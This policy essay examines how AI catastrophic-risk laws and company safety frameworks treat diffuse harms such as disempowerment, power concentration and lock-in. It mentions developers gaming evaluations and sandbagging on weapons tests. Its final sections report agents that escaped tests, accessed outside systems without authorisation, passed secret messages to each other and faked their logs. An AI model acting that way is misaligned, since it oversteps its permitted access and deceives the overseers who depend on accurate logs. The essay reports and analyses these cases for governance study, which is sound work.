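Once a number has legal consequences, companies have a reason to improve the number without reducing the harm. In the concentration example, the two largest companies could each move half their computing power into a new company with different shareholders but the same political connections. The index would drop from 3,000 to 1,750, just below the official threshold. HumanAgencyBench has a similar weakness. A model loses 4 of its 10 points if its clarifying question misses the most important gap in the user's query, so a model that always asked an irrelevant question might still keep up to 6. The average model scored 2.4. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to treat the scores as targets.

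Companies may also have a commercial reason to game such a test. Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion than to the average conversation. A developer that made its model less flattering might therefore lose customers to one that only trained its model to recognise the test.

Regulators can make gaming harder by using several measures and keeping the test questions secret. Sturgeon and colleagues generated their queries automatically, so an evaluator could produce a new set for every model. When measuring who controls computing power, an authority could count whoever has the final say over a data centre rather than its formal owner. Tests for countable harms can also be gamed, since a developer could train a model to do badly on a weapons test.

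### Irreversibility that shows only afterwards

Lock-in is the hardest of the diffuse harms to measure, because by the time there is evidence that something is permanent, it is too late to act. An extreme example is the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of unrecoverable collapse, which requires world output to stay below $1 trillion a year, or the population below 1 million, for a million years.

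A falling democracy score is weak evidence of lock-in. Nord and colleagues count 18 countries that are becoming more democratic, 10 of which are reversing an earlier decline. When an autocracy begins to democratise, it succeeds 70% of the time. However, this record may not hold for a regime that has automated its army and civil service.

The best reply is to measure the remaining means of reversal instead of trying to observe permanence. One of these is a ruler's need for human cooperation, so a government could report what share of its police and military decisions still need a person's consent. It could also hold drills in which a tax office or hospital works without its AI systems for a week and counts the cases it completes. If an agency completed 90% of its normal work in one drill and 40% in another three years later, it would be losing the ability to change course, and legislators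 could respond while some of that ability remained.

A drill would work for measuring dependence on AI, but much less well for measuring power. Only an actual transfer of power would show whether an automated army would obey a new government, and a ruler who intended to stay in office would have little reason to allow one.

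## Definitions and duties without a number

A law can set a standard in words, as negligence law does, without waiting for a good measure of lost influence or entrenched power. The European Union has gone furthest with this approach. Its AI Act covers damage to fundamental rights and to society without setting a minimum number of victims, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it against model developers since August 2026. Members of Congress have proposed several looser versions, but none has passed.

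### The European definition

The AI Act reserves its heaviest duties on general-purpose models for those with "systemic risk". Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk has to meet three conditions:

- It is specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole".
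- It can spread at scale along the value chain, from the developer to the companies that build products on its model and on to their users.

The definition doesn't require harm to come from a single incident or by a listed route. Suppose that one developer's model replaces staff in thousands of public agencies, and officials gradually lose the ability to overrule it. A regulator and the developer could disagree about whether the definition covers this, and no number would settle the dispute. The regulator could call it a foreseeable harm to society that spreads at scale. The developer could answer that cheaper models can do the same office work, so the risk isn't specific to the most advanced capabilities.

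The Act does use a number to decide which models it covers. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk.

Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents. A single death or a breach of the laws that protect fundamental rights can be a serious incident.

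### Four required risks and a search for others

A duty to assess harm to "society as a whole" gives a developer little idea of where to start. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, provides the detail. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Developers that don't sign must show in another way that they comply with the Act.

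Every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess four risks:

- **Weapons:** the model makes chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents easier or more damaging.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

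The first three resemble the American routes. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, they also match the subjects that leading AI companies had already agreed to test for through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Manipulation is the main addition, since it can damage a democracy without killing anyone. But the Code describes it as strategic distortion that targets people, which leaves out a chatbot that confirms a lonely user's delusions because users reward flattery, even if it does so in thousands of conversations a day. The loss-of-control entry also leaves out gradual disempowerment, because people can lose influence over society while each model remains easy to direct and shut down.

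Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. They first list the dangers their model could pose to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, drawing on past incidents and information from the Commission's AI Office. The Code's examples include the concentration of power and threats to democratic processes. Signatories then analyse each danger's sources and nature, and decide which ones are systemic. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* notes that the relevant features include whether a harm builds on itself and whether it is "difficult or impossible to reverse". A developer could therefore identify lock-in as a systemic risk of its own model, but it could also complete the process and find no systemic risks beyond the required four.

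### What changed between the drafts

The Code's first draft had a longer main list.

| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons, cyber offence, loss of control | Main list | Main list | Required |
| Use of models to automate AI research | Main list | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
| Manipulation | Main list, defined broadly | Main list | Required, defined more narrowly |
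| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Main list | Optional list | Example to consider |

The first draft's entry on manipulation included loss of trust in the media and the homogenisation of knowledge. Homogenisation is close to the narrowing of beliefs that Qiu and colleagues tried to measure in ChatGPT conversations. Both harms can occur without a manipulator, and the final wording about strategic distortion doesn't cover them.

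The Code justifies its choice of four required risks by their nature and sources and by approaches in other countries. The legal case for moving discrimination rests on the first condition of the Act's definition. A simple program for sorting job applications can discriminate against thousands of people, so the harm isn't specific to the most advanced models. Other parts of EU law also deal with discrimination. This reasoning is weaker for concentration of power, where much of the concern is about what only the most capable models could do.

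In March 2025, members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act objected that a voluntary code was reinterpreting a law that legislators had already agreed, and that developers would be free to ignore risks to fundamental rights and democracy. The final Code partly addresses their objections by requiring signatories to consider these risks, but each developer still makes the initial judgment about whether its model poses them.

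### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to demand documents from developers, evaluate their models and order them to correct problems. It can fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026). For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum fine is €1.2 billion, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. In September a Commission spokesman said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before the powers took effect (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026).

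The AI Office sent its first formal questions in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets: one went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data, and the other covered security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor models after release. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of systemic-risk models also had to answer questions about their duties under Article 55.

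The attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents then became the main subject. On 6 November the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that both companies had reported incidents but that the Commission had learned of some from the press. The office also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). In October, Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* noted that the Commission had found no breach and imposed no penalty, and the November reports mention only further questions.

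The public dispute so far has been about when the Act applies, not about what "society as a whole" means. The Act exempts most research and testing before a model's release, so some lawyers think it doesn't cover agents that escaped during a test. A Commission official told journalists that the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as it did at Hugging Face. The American definition would cause less trouble here because it expressly covers a model's development and storage.

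Someone who believes that a model is eroding democracy can't use the AI Office's public complaints tool, because the tool doesn't cover the duties on general-purpose models. Help Net Security explains that companies building on a model can complain about its developer, and that insiders can report anonymously. The office also has a panel of 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The panel may formally warn the office about a model that poses a "concrete identifiable risk", a description that fits a danger from weapons better than a slow loss of influence.

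### A duty to take reasonable care

The Senate bill that Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating in September 2026 would have applied a long-established legal standard, the "duty of care", to AI developers. They would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The commerce secretary could demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps and send government auditors to test its products. Reuters could not determine what would count as "reasonable", according to its report in Business Standard, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

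American courts have long experience with that word. In a 1947 case about a drifting barge, Judge Learned Hand suggested that a precaution is reasonable when:

B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of that harm. Suppose a safeguard costs $5 million a year and would prevent an attack that has a 1% yearly chance of causing $900 million in damage. The expected loss is $9 million a year, so a careful company would pay for the safeguard even though the attack falls below the $1 billion threshold. A duty of care can therefore protect against harms of any size.

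The Hand formula for negligence works less well for diffuse harms, because nobody can estimate their probability or the size of the loss. Courts often look instead at what other careful companies do. Since only a few companies train frontier models, they could largely set their own standard. In a letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 19 other organisations asked for a law under which the government, not the companies, sets binding safety standards (ARI, 2026).

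The bill might not have covered diffuse harms anyway. Cruz said he and the other two senators were working on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. The negotiators published no text, so the bill may even have defined "catastrophic" with a number. By the end of September the talks had stalled, and Cruz said his committee could take up a bill only after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

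Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed a different use of the courts that month. His plan would make companies liable for harm from agents they had designed recklessly, and his examples were an agent that crashes a hospital emergency room and one that shuts down a bank (MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*). Such a law needs no definition of catastrophe, but victims must be able to trace their losses to a particular agent, which rules out most diffuse harms.

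### Weighing benefits against catastrophic risk

The FRONTIER Act's audit benchmark requires a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This also sounds like a standard, but the bill defines catastrophic risk by countable harms, so an outside verifier would give no weight to gradual disempowerment. The verifier would have to consider the probability and magnitude of both the benefits and the harms that do count.

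A model might have anticipated benefits of $3 billion, while an attack would cost $2 trillion. If the attack has a one-in-a-thousand chance, its expected cost is $2 billion and the model passes, but at two in a thousand the expected cost is $4 billion and the model fails. No existing test can distinguish between these two probabilities. The verifier would also have to put a value on deaths to compare them with commercial gains. Because the benchmark compares costs with benefits, a more useful model could pass with weaker safeguards.

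The US House of Representatives text gives this judgement to the licensed verifier, which would report at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to describe its corrections, and the verifier would then have seven days to give an opinion on them. The section provides no way to appeal that opinion. It penalises offences such as refusing access or misleading the government, but not failing the benchmark. If the failure posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the verifier would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

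A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to fall short, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. That would encourage verifiers to be strict, but the bill would also protect licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes they had failed to foresee.

### A list that includes civil liberties

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, comes closer to what the critics want. It would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy to assess the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents". These include loss of control, threats to critical infrastructure and use of AI as a weapon by foreign adversaries, but also a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets. The bill sets no minimum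 number of victims and doesn't define "significant".

Developers of the largest models would have to give the department whatever it requested for the tests, including code, training data and model weights. A company that released a model without complying could owe at least $1 million a day. The vague part of the bill determines what the government studies, so a court could enforce the penalty without deciding whether anyone's civil liberties had eroded. It would only need to determine whether the company had handed over the material.

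The bill calls an erosion of civil liberties an "incident", although a slow erosion may have no date. The department would also have to invent a test for this kind of harm. A laboratory can measure whether a model helps to break into a power grid, but a model's effect on economic competition depends on who buys it, what they do with it and how their rivals respond.

### Separate methods for sudden and slow risks

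Another possible design comes from the United Kingdom's National Risk Register, which the Cabinet Office updated in January 2025. The register covers acute risks such as terrorist attacks, floods and major cyberattacks. For each risk, officials describe a reasonable worst case and score its likelihood and impact. Deaths, costs and disruption to essential services all contribute to the impact score.

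In July 2025 the government published a separate *Chronic Risks Analysis* for long-term problems that gradually weaken the economy, society or national security. It describes how each problem is developing and how it could make sudden emergencies more likely or more severe, but it doesn't rate the problems on the scale used for acute risks.

A law on advanced AI could copy this division. Developers would assess possible attacks against a casualty threshold and report each year on slower changes, such as how many hospitals could no longer work without their models. The casualty assessment would cover a failure that killed 200 patients overnight, while the annual reports would cover the ten years of growing dependence that preceded it. The threshold could then stay as strict as its defenders like, since it would no longer have to cover every kind of harm.

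The British documents guide government planning and place no duties on AI developers, so they don't show whether such a law would work. The law might also address the slow risks only through its weaker half, which requires companies to file reports but doesn't require anyone to act on them. A government would be a poor judge of the danger from its own use of AI to entrench itself.

### Who decides, and how a developer could object

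| Approach | Who decides | On what evidence | How a developer could contest the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The developer first, then the Commission | The developer's risk assessment, documents, the AI Office's evaluations | Respond to the Commission's preliminary findings, then go to the EU courts, which can cancel or reduce a fine |
| Senate duty of care | The commerce secretary | Proof of reasonable steps, government audits | Challenge an order blocking a model in federal court |
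| FRONTIER Act benchmark | A licensed verifier | The verifier's own methods, which the Commerce Department approves | Reply in writing; no appeal against the verifier's opinion |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | The Department of Energy | Government tests and the developer's materials | Presumably through ordinary court review |
| UK risk documents | The Cabinet Office and other departments | Scenarios and scores for acute risks, trends and expert judgement for chronic ones | No decision to contest |

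European developers have the firmest legal protection, even though the definition that applies to them is the vaguest. Before the Commission can order safeguards against a systemic risk, its own evaluation of the model must have raised a "serious and substantiated concern". A company accused of harming society as a whole could therefore ask a judge to examine the evidence for that concern, though no court has yet had to do so.

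### How the European definition narrowed

The Act protects fundamental rights and society in general, but the Code requires every signatory to assess only four risks. When enforcement began, however, the Commission said that developers of the most advanced models must address threats to fundamental rights as well as the four risks, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

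The Code's detailed instructions also reintroduce measurement. For each of the four risks, a signatory must define measurable tiers based on what its model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. For any other systemic risk, the signatory may use a different test if tiers aren't suitable. The Code thus allows for harms that nobody can measure, but its most precise instructions cover the dangers developers already knew how to test.

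The AI Office's published questions about safety have followed the same pattern, from security and outside testing to agents that escaped. None of the reports mentions a question about dependence on AI or the concentration of power. That may change, since the office has had its powers for only a few months and began with urgent incidents. Because the Act has no casualty threshold, a threshold can't explain why its duties narrowed.

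Uuk summarises an open letter to EU leaders that objects that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The letter calls for the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. A developer's claim that its model doesn't concentrate power would be harder to check, because the AI Office would first have to decide what evidence could disprove it, and neither the Act nor the Code specifies any.

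## Whether the thresholds cause the neglect

The narrowing of Europe's duties is a reason to doubt that the American thresholds cause the neglect of diffuse harms, though this evidence comes from a different legal system and covers only a few months of enforcement. A better answer requires comparing how much attention diffuse harms get now with how much they would get without the thresholds.

### What company policies cover

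METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares the safety policies of frontier developers. The December edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists the threat models in 12 companies' policies, meaning the ways each company thinks its models could lead to severe harm. Adding them up gives these totals, with Cohere's provisions on malware counted under cyberattacks:

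| Risk | Policies that cover it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Biological, chemical or other mass-casualty weapons | 11 |
| Cyberattacks | 11 |
| Automated AI research | 6 |
| Loss of control, misalignment or autonomous operation | 5 |
| Manipulation or persuasion | 2 |
| Illegal discrimination | 2 |
| Gradual disempowerment, power concentration or lock-in | 0 |

Some policies have changed since then. METR's entry for Meta lists only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* mentions loss-of-control provisions at Meta. Google DeepMind revised its framework in April 2026.

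The zero in the last row shows that diffuse harms are missing from the documents companies use to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, but it doesn't show that the companies ignore these harms. Anthropic's policy has no entry for disempowerment, yet two Anthropic employees helped write the study that looked for it in 1.5 million Claude conversations.

### What the benchmarks test

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examined six widely used benchmarks containing 194,955 questions. The researchers used a Google model to label each question with the abilities and tendencies it tested, from those named in the EU's Code of Practice. On a sample of 597 questions, the model's agreement with human experts was 0.75 for abilities and 0.82 for tendencies, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers then grouped the results under the Code's four required risks.

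| Risk | Related questions | Share of all questions | Questions on the dangerous ability itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 |
| Weapons | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | None on evading oversight, self-replication or automating AI research |

The figure of 88.2% is misleading. About 94% of the questions behind it test for factual errors or social bias, and the researchers count a wrong answer to an ordinary exam question as a possible sign of "hallucination". Only 642 questions, or 0.3% of the total, test whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive anyone.

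These benchmarks provide no evidence that weapons tests have displaced all other tests. Their writers favoured facts and stereotypes, which are easy to test with multiple-choice questions. But the study left out specialist tests, including one from SecureBio that OpenAI and Anthropic use, so it understates how much developers test for weapons.

It also can't measure the neglect of diffuse harms, because its 22 categories include power-seeking by a model but not the concentration of power among people or a society's dependence on AI. A question about either would have gone into another category or none.

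A newer project has the same limitation. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) describes a website that sorts existing safety benchmarks under the same four risks and gives models and companies letter grades. Officials can use it to compare companies on manipulation, but not on whether their products concentrate power. Critics predicted that a legal definition would shape the evidence in this way, but here the categories come from a list of required risks in a code that has no casualty threshold.

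### How many people work on power concentration

Hadshar knows of "a few dozen people" at a handful of organisations who work on extreme power concentration driven by AI, and says even fewer do so full time. As of September 2025, she knew of only one public round of grants for this work, worth $4 million, though private funders offered more. Her figures show that the field is small, but she gives no matching count for AI and weapons, so we can't tell how much smaller it is than the others.

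Many more people in governments, courts, universities and civil society work on power concentration in general. Hadshar also gives reasons for the low number that are unrelated to legislation. Research is at an early stage and there are few jobs. She advises most people to keep the risk in mind instead of working on it directly, because clumsy efforts could give ideas to people who want power or set off a scramble for it.

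Job displacement gets plenty of political attention, but usually as a threat to incomes. In *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, the AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone recalls a 2023 Senate hearing at which Senator Blumenthal quoted Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on superhuman intelligence as a threat to humanity's existence, and suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. People on Twitter mocked the suggestion. Whittlestone thinks the two threats may be more closely related than they seem, since people who no longer do economically important work may lose control of the resources they need to survive.

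She wonders whether policy proposals on jobs are scarce partly because people who worry about extreme risks don't see the subject as theirs, or as neglected. This is a conjecture, but it would explain how disempowerment could go unstudied. Labour economists would be asking how displaced workers will get an income, and safety researchers would be asking whether a model will escape, so neither group would have to study who still has influence once most people have an income but no work.

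### Companies chose their risks before the laws did

The state laws can't have caused the companies' focus on weapons and cyberattacks, because the focus is older than any of them. Anthropic piloted the first policy in September 2023, and OpenAI introduced its own late that year, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Google DeepMind had one too by August 2024, when METR published the first edition of its comparison. California's governor didn't sign SB 53 until September 2025, the month Hadshar's figures cover.

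Companies sometimes act in anticipation of a law, and California's legislators debated SB 1047 for much of 2024. The prospect of that law might explain some later company policies, but not those from 2023.

Much of the influence appears to have run from companies to legislators. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that new legislation builds the companies' frameworks into its reporting requirements. CSIS finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that "mirror industrial practice" became law. According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 53 once defined "dangerous capabilities" separately, but legislators folded that definition into the one for catastrophic risk. Nine of the 12 policies METR compared are built around capability thresholds, so the companies' safety teams would have been familiar with the phrase "dangerous capabilities".

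A law passed after companies have already focused on certain risks can still keep their attention there. The Future of Life Institute reports that companies published and updated their frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The frameworks closely follow the lists of risks in the legal requirements. The one Anthropic published to comply with SB 53 covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control. OpenAI's single framework for California and the EU also covers harmful manipulation, which the European Code requires but California does not.

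OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes California's count in its definition of systemic risk, though only for "fatalities", not serious injuries. OpenAI still covered manipulation once another set of rules named it. This suggests that the choice of listed risks affects a company's framework more than the threshold does. It is also consistent with the clause-by-clause test of the American definitions, in which lowering the threshold to one death brought in none of the diffuse harms.

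### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

The clearest case of a numerical threshold excluding a diffuse harm comes from a company, not a legislature. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, reproduced in AGORA's archive, tracked four risks (cyberattacks, weapons, persuasion and model autonomy) and graded each from "low" to "critical".

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the April 2025 version, tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria:

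- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a causal path from the model's abilities to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests of the model's abilities can closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could reach OpenAI's own threshold for casualties or economic damage.
- **Net new:** nobody could cause the same harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools available in 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to remedy it.

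OpenAI's framework no longer lists persuasion. OpenAI explains that the framework covers risks "meeting a specific definition of severe harms", citing the count of deaths and dollars, and that persuasion doesn't fit the criteria. It adds that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and says it will handle persuasion through other means, such as banning the use of its products for political campaigning and investigating influence operations. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics singled out this removal.

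In the same document, OpenAI treats nuclear weapons differently from persuasion. A nuclear attack could easily kill thousands of people, enough to meet the count, but OpenAI says it can't fully study the risk outside a classified setting. It therefore moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a second list of "research categories", for which it promises to develop better threat models and tests. It dropped persuasion from the framework entirely, although it had already graded that risk on a scale.

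This only partly supports the critics' argument. OpenAI adopted its own threshold, which was far higher than California's, months before SB 53 passed. Nobody outside the company knows whether it then assigned fewer people to persuasion. A legal list led OpenAI to bring the subject back as "harmful manipulation" in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, but the company does not yet have a mature way to assess it. The framework sets out three tiers of capability for each of the other risks but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

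Lock-in would meet the last of the five criteria, since by definition nobody can easily remedy it. It would probably fail on measurability, and also on severity unless it killed people or did enormous economic damage. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI's framework applies only to "specific named and measurable things that might go wrong". eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI was preparing another version in August 2026. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the existing framework to classify the company's Astra model as a critical cyber risk.

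Developers seem to look for dangers that are both testable and extremely destructive. Measurability alone doesn't explain what they track. Social bias is among the easiest risks to test, and one of the benchmarks that Prandi and colleagues examined has 58,492 questions about it. Yet only two of the 12 company policies cover illegal discrimination, and the American definitions of catastrophic risk leave it out.

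### Agencies, politicians and security experts

The US government also favoured testable dangers without setting a casualty threshold. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the centre to focus its evaluations on "demonstrable risks", and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. Those instructions give the centre little reason to study diffuse harms.

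Politics probably contributes to the neglect too. A politician of either party can oppose bioterrorism without criticising a domestic interest group, but measures against power concentration restrict particular companies and officials, some of whom will vote on the measures or fund campaigns. This would make diffuse harms hard to legislate on even if researchers had excellent data.

Developers can also draw on established professions to study weapons and hacking. Specialists designed OpenAI's biological tests, which cover five stages of making a weapon: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Cybersecurity firms can supply people who already break into networks professionally. But no profession has an agreed list of the stages by which citizens lose influence over their government. The risks that a company's first safety hires identify will reflect their training.

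The evidence for these two explanations is circumstantial, and both overlap with the others. If officials and executives prefer to address dangers they can demonstrate, that preference could have produced the numerical thresholds, the company criteria and the centre's instructions. The thresholds would then result from the neglect rather than cause it, and deleting them would change little.

### The case of loss of control

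A danger can be included in a definition of catastrophic risk without victims or good data, and loss of control is the best example. It appears in all three state laws, the European Code, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and Anthropic's draft, although no model that escaped its developer's control had killed anyone when California's legislators and the Code's drafters adopted it in 2025. A lack of casualties therefore can't explain why gradual disempowerment is left out.

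Loss of control may have been included in policy definitions of catastrophic risk because researchers had already built tests for it. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the team that later became METR tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources, and found it ineffective at doing so. That gave companies and officials a concrete example of such a test.

The tests were still immature when the category became law, though. In April 2025 OpenAI moved long-range autonomy and autonomous replication, two parts of its old autonomy category, to the research list because the threat models weren't "sufficiently mature". Four months later Prandi and colleagues found no benchmark questions on evading oversight or self-replication. Of the 844 questions they linked to loss of control, 813 concerned misalignment, and most of those tested knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy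 exams. In its framework for SB 53, OpenAI still describes most of its tiers for this risk as exploratory.

A risk therefore didn't need good tests to be included in policy definitions of catastrophic risk. It seems to have mattered more that people could imagine a test. A developer can put one model in a sealed computer environment, watch whether it tries to get out, and retrain it if it does. There is no such experiment for gradual disempowerment. It is also easy to describe a loss-of control incident in which a model acts and people die, so loss of control fits easily beside weapons in a definition based on a single incident.

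Supporters of broader laws can take some encouragement from this history. A danger can become a legal category while the research on it is still tentative, if the people who want it regulated describe it precisely enough and find a duty that one developer can carry out. Manipulation has become a legal category in Europe. The part of power concentration that involves hidden loyalties might become one too, since an auditor can examine a particular model for signs of them.

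### What would settle the question

The most direct evidence would be the number of staff and the amount of money that developers devoted to each risk before and after SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. The simplest calculation compares the change at companies the law covers with the change elsewhere:

Effect = (C₂ − C₁) − (U₂ − U₁)

C₁ and C₂ are the numbers of people working on diffuse harms at covered developers before and after that date, and U₁ and U₂ are the same counts at similar organisations that the law doesn't cover. If the covered developers went from 10 people to 12 while the others went from 10 to 16, the estimated effect would be 2 − 6, or −4, and growth would have hidden some diversion of staff away from diffuse harms.

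The comparison assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. That may not be true, because frontier developers are few and differ in many ways from smaller companies and universities. If a developer hired a researcher away from a university, both numbers would change, and the calculation would count one move twice. Anyone making the comparison would therefore need to track where people came from. They would also need to start the "before" period in 2023 to allow for companies that acted in anticipation of a law.

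The first half of 2026 is the most useful period to study because the attack on Hugging Face in July or the start of European enforcement in August could have led companies to hire more cybersecurity staff, regardless of what California required.

A second comparison could separate the effect of listing a risk from the effect of setting a casualty threshold. The European Code requires every signatory to assess manipulation but not concentration of power, and sets no casualty threshold for either. If the number of staff working on manipulation grew much faster at companies that signed the Code than at companies that did not, that would suggest that listing a risk, rather than setting a casualty threshold, attracts effort.

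Outsiders don't know how many people at AI companies work on each risk. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*. Any count of how many of the team's members work on each risk would probably be disputed too. Job advertisements, research papers and the tests published with each model would give a rough idea, but would miss work that companies don't disclose.

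A legislature could get the figures by requiring large developers to report their safety staff and spending by category, including one for diffuse societal harms. If staff and spending on these harms fell after January 2026 while rising at comparable organisations, critics would have good evidence that the law had diverted resources. If both were close to zero before and after, critics could instead fault the law for missing a chance to require the work.

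## Whether the thresholds make the rules enforceable

Defenders of countable thresholds say that companies, officials and judges can apply them without much argument. The incidents of 2026 were the first test of this claim. The rule worked in the sense that California officials soon concluded that the attack on Hugging Face fell short of the state's reporting requirements. But this left them with nothing to enforce, and when the state sued OpenAI in November, it used older laws with no casualty or dollar threshold.

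### Three incidents below the threshold

In July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and accessed parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure. California also alleges that OpenAI models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases where its models had accessed real organisations' systems. An Anthropic manager told California legislators on August 10 that no customer data was affected, according to the hearing transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026).

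None of the accounts mentions a death, an injury or damage close to $1 billion. Infobae's *OpenAI enfrenta una nueva citación judicial por los riesgos cibernéticos* (2026) reports that by the end of September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents and was spending over $500,000 a day on reviewing its records. The cost of a review isn't property damage, and at $500,000 a day it would take 2,000 days to reach $1 billion.

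| Incident | Reported harm | Over 50 casualties or $1 billion? | Reportable under SB 53? | Reportable under the FRONTIER Act, if enacted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | Access to parts of the company's infrastructure | No | No, according to state officials | Probably |
| OpenAI models on Australian government websites | Access to non-public data (alleged) | No | Probably not | Probably, if OpenAI had lost control of the models |
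| Anthropic models in three organisations | Access to their systems | No | No, according to Mission Local | Unclear |

Jonathan Snow is a deputy director at the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which receives reports under SB 53. He told the August hearing that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold". Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the law also didn't cover the Anthropic incidents or similar ones at Meta. A Cal OES spokesperson told the site that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

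Snow gave his answer within a month of the attack, which supports the defenders' claim that a definite threshold is easy to apply. But he didn't say which threshold he meant. In her reply, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, listed the 50 casualties and the $1 billion among the requirements. For a loss of control, though, SB 53 requires only one death or bodily injury. The attack hurt nobody, so it was not reportable as a loss of control, and lowering the threshold from 50 people to two would have made no difference.

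### A category that nobody discussed

SB 53's reporting category for models that deceive their own developer applies even if nobody is hurt. According to Mission Local, METR's investigation found that OpenAI's agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Agents that do this and then break into another company arguably fit the category.

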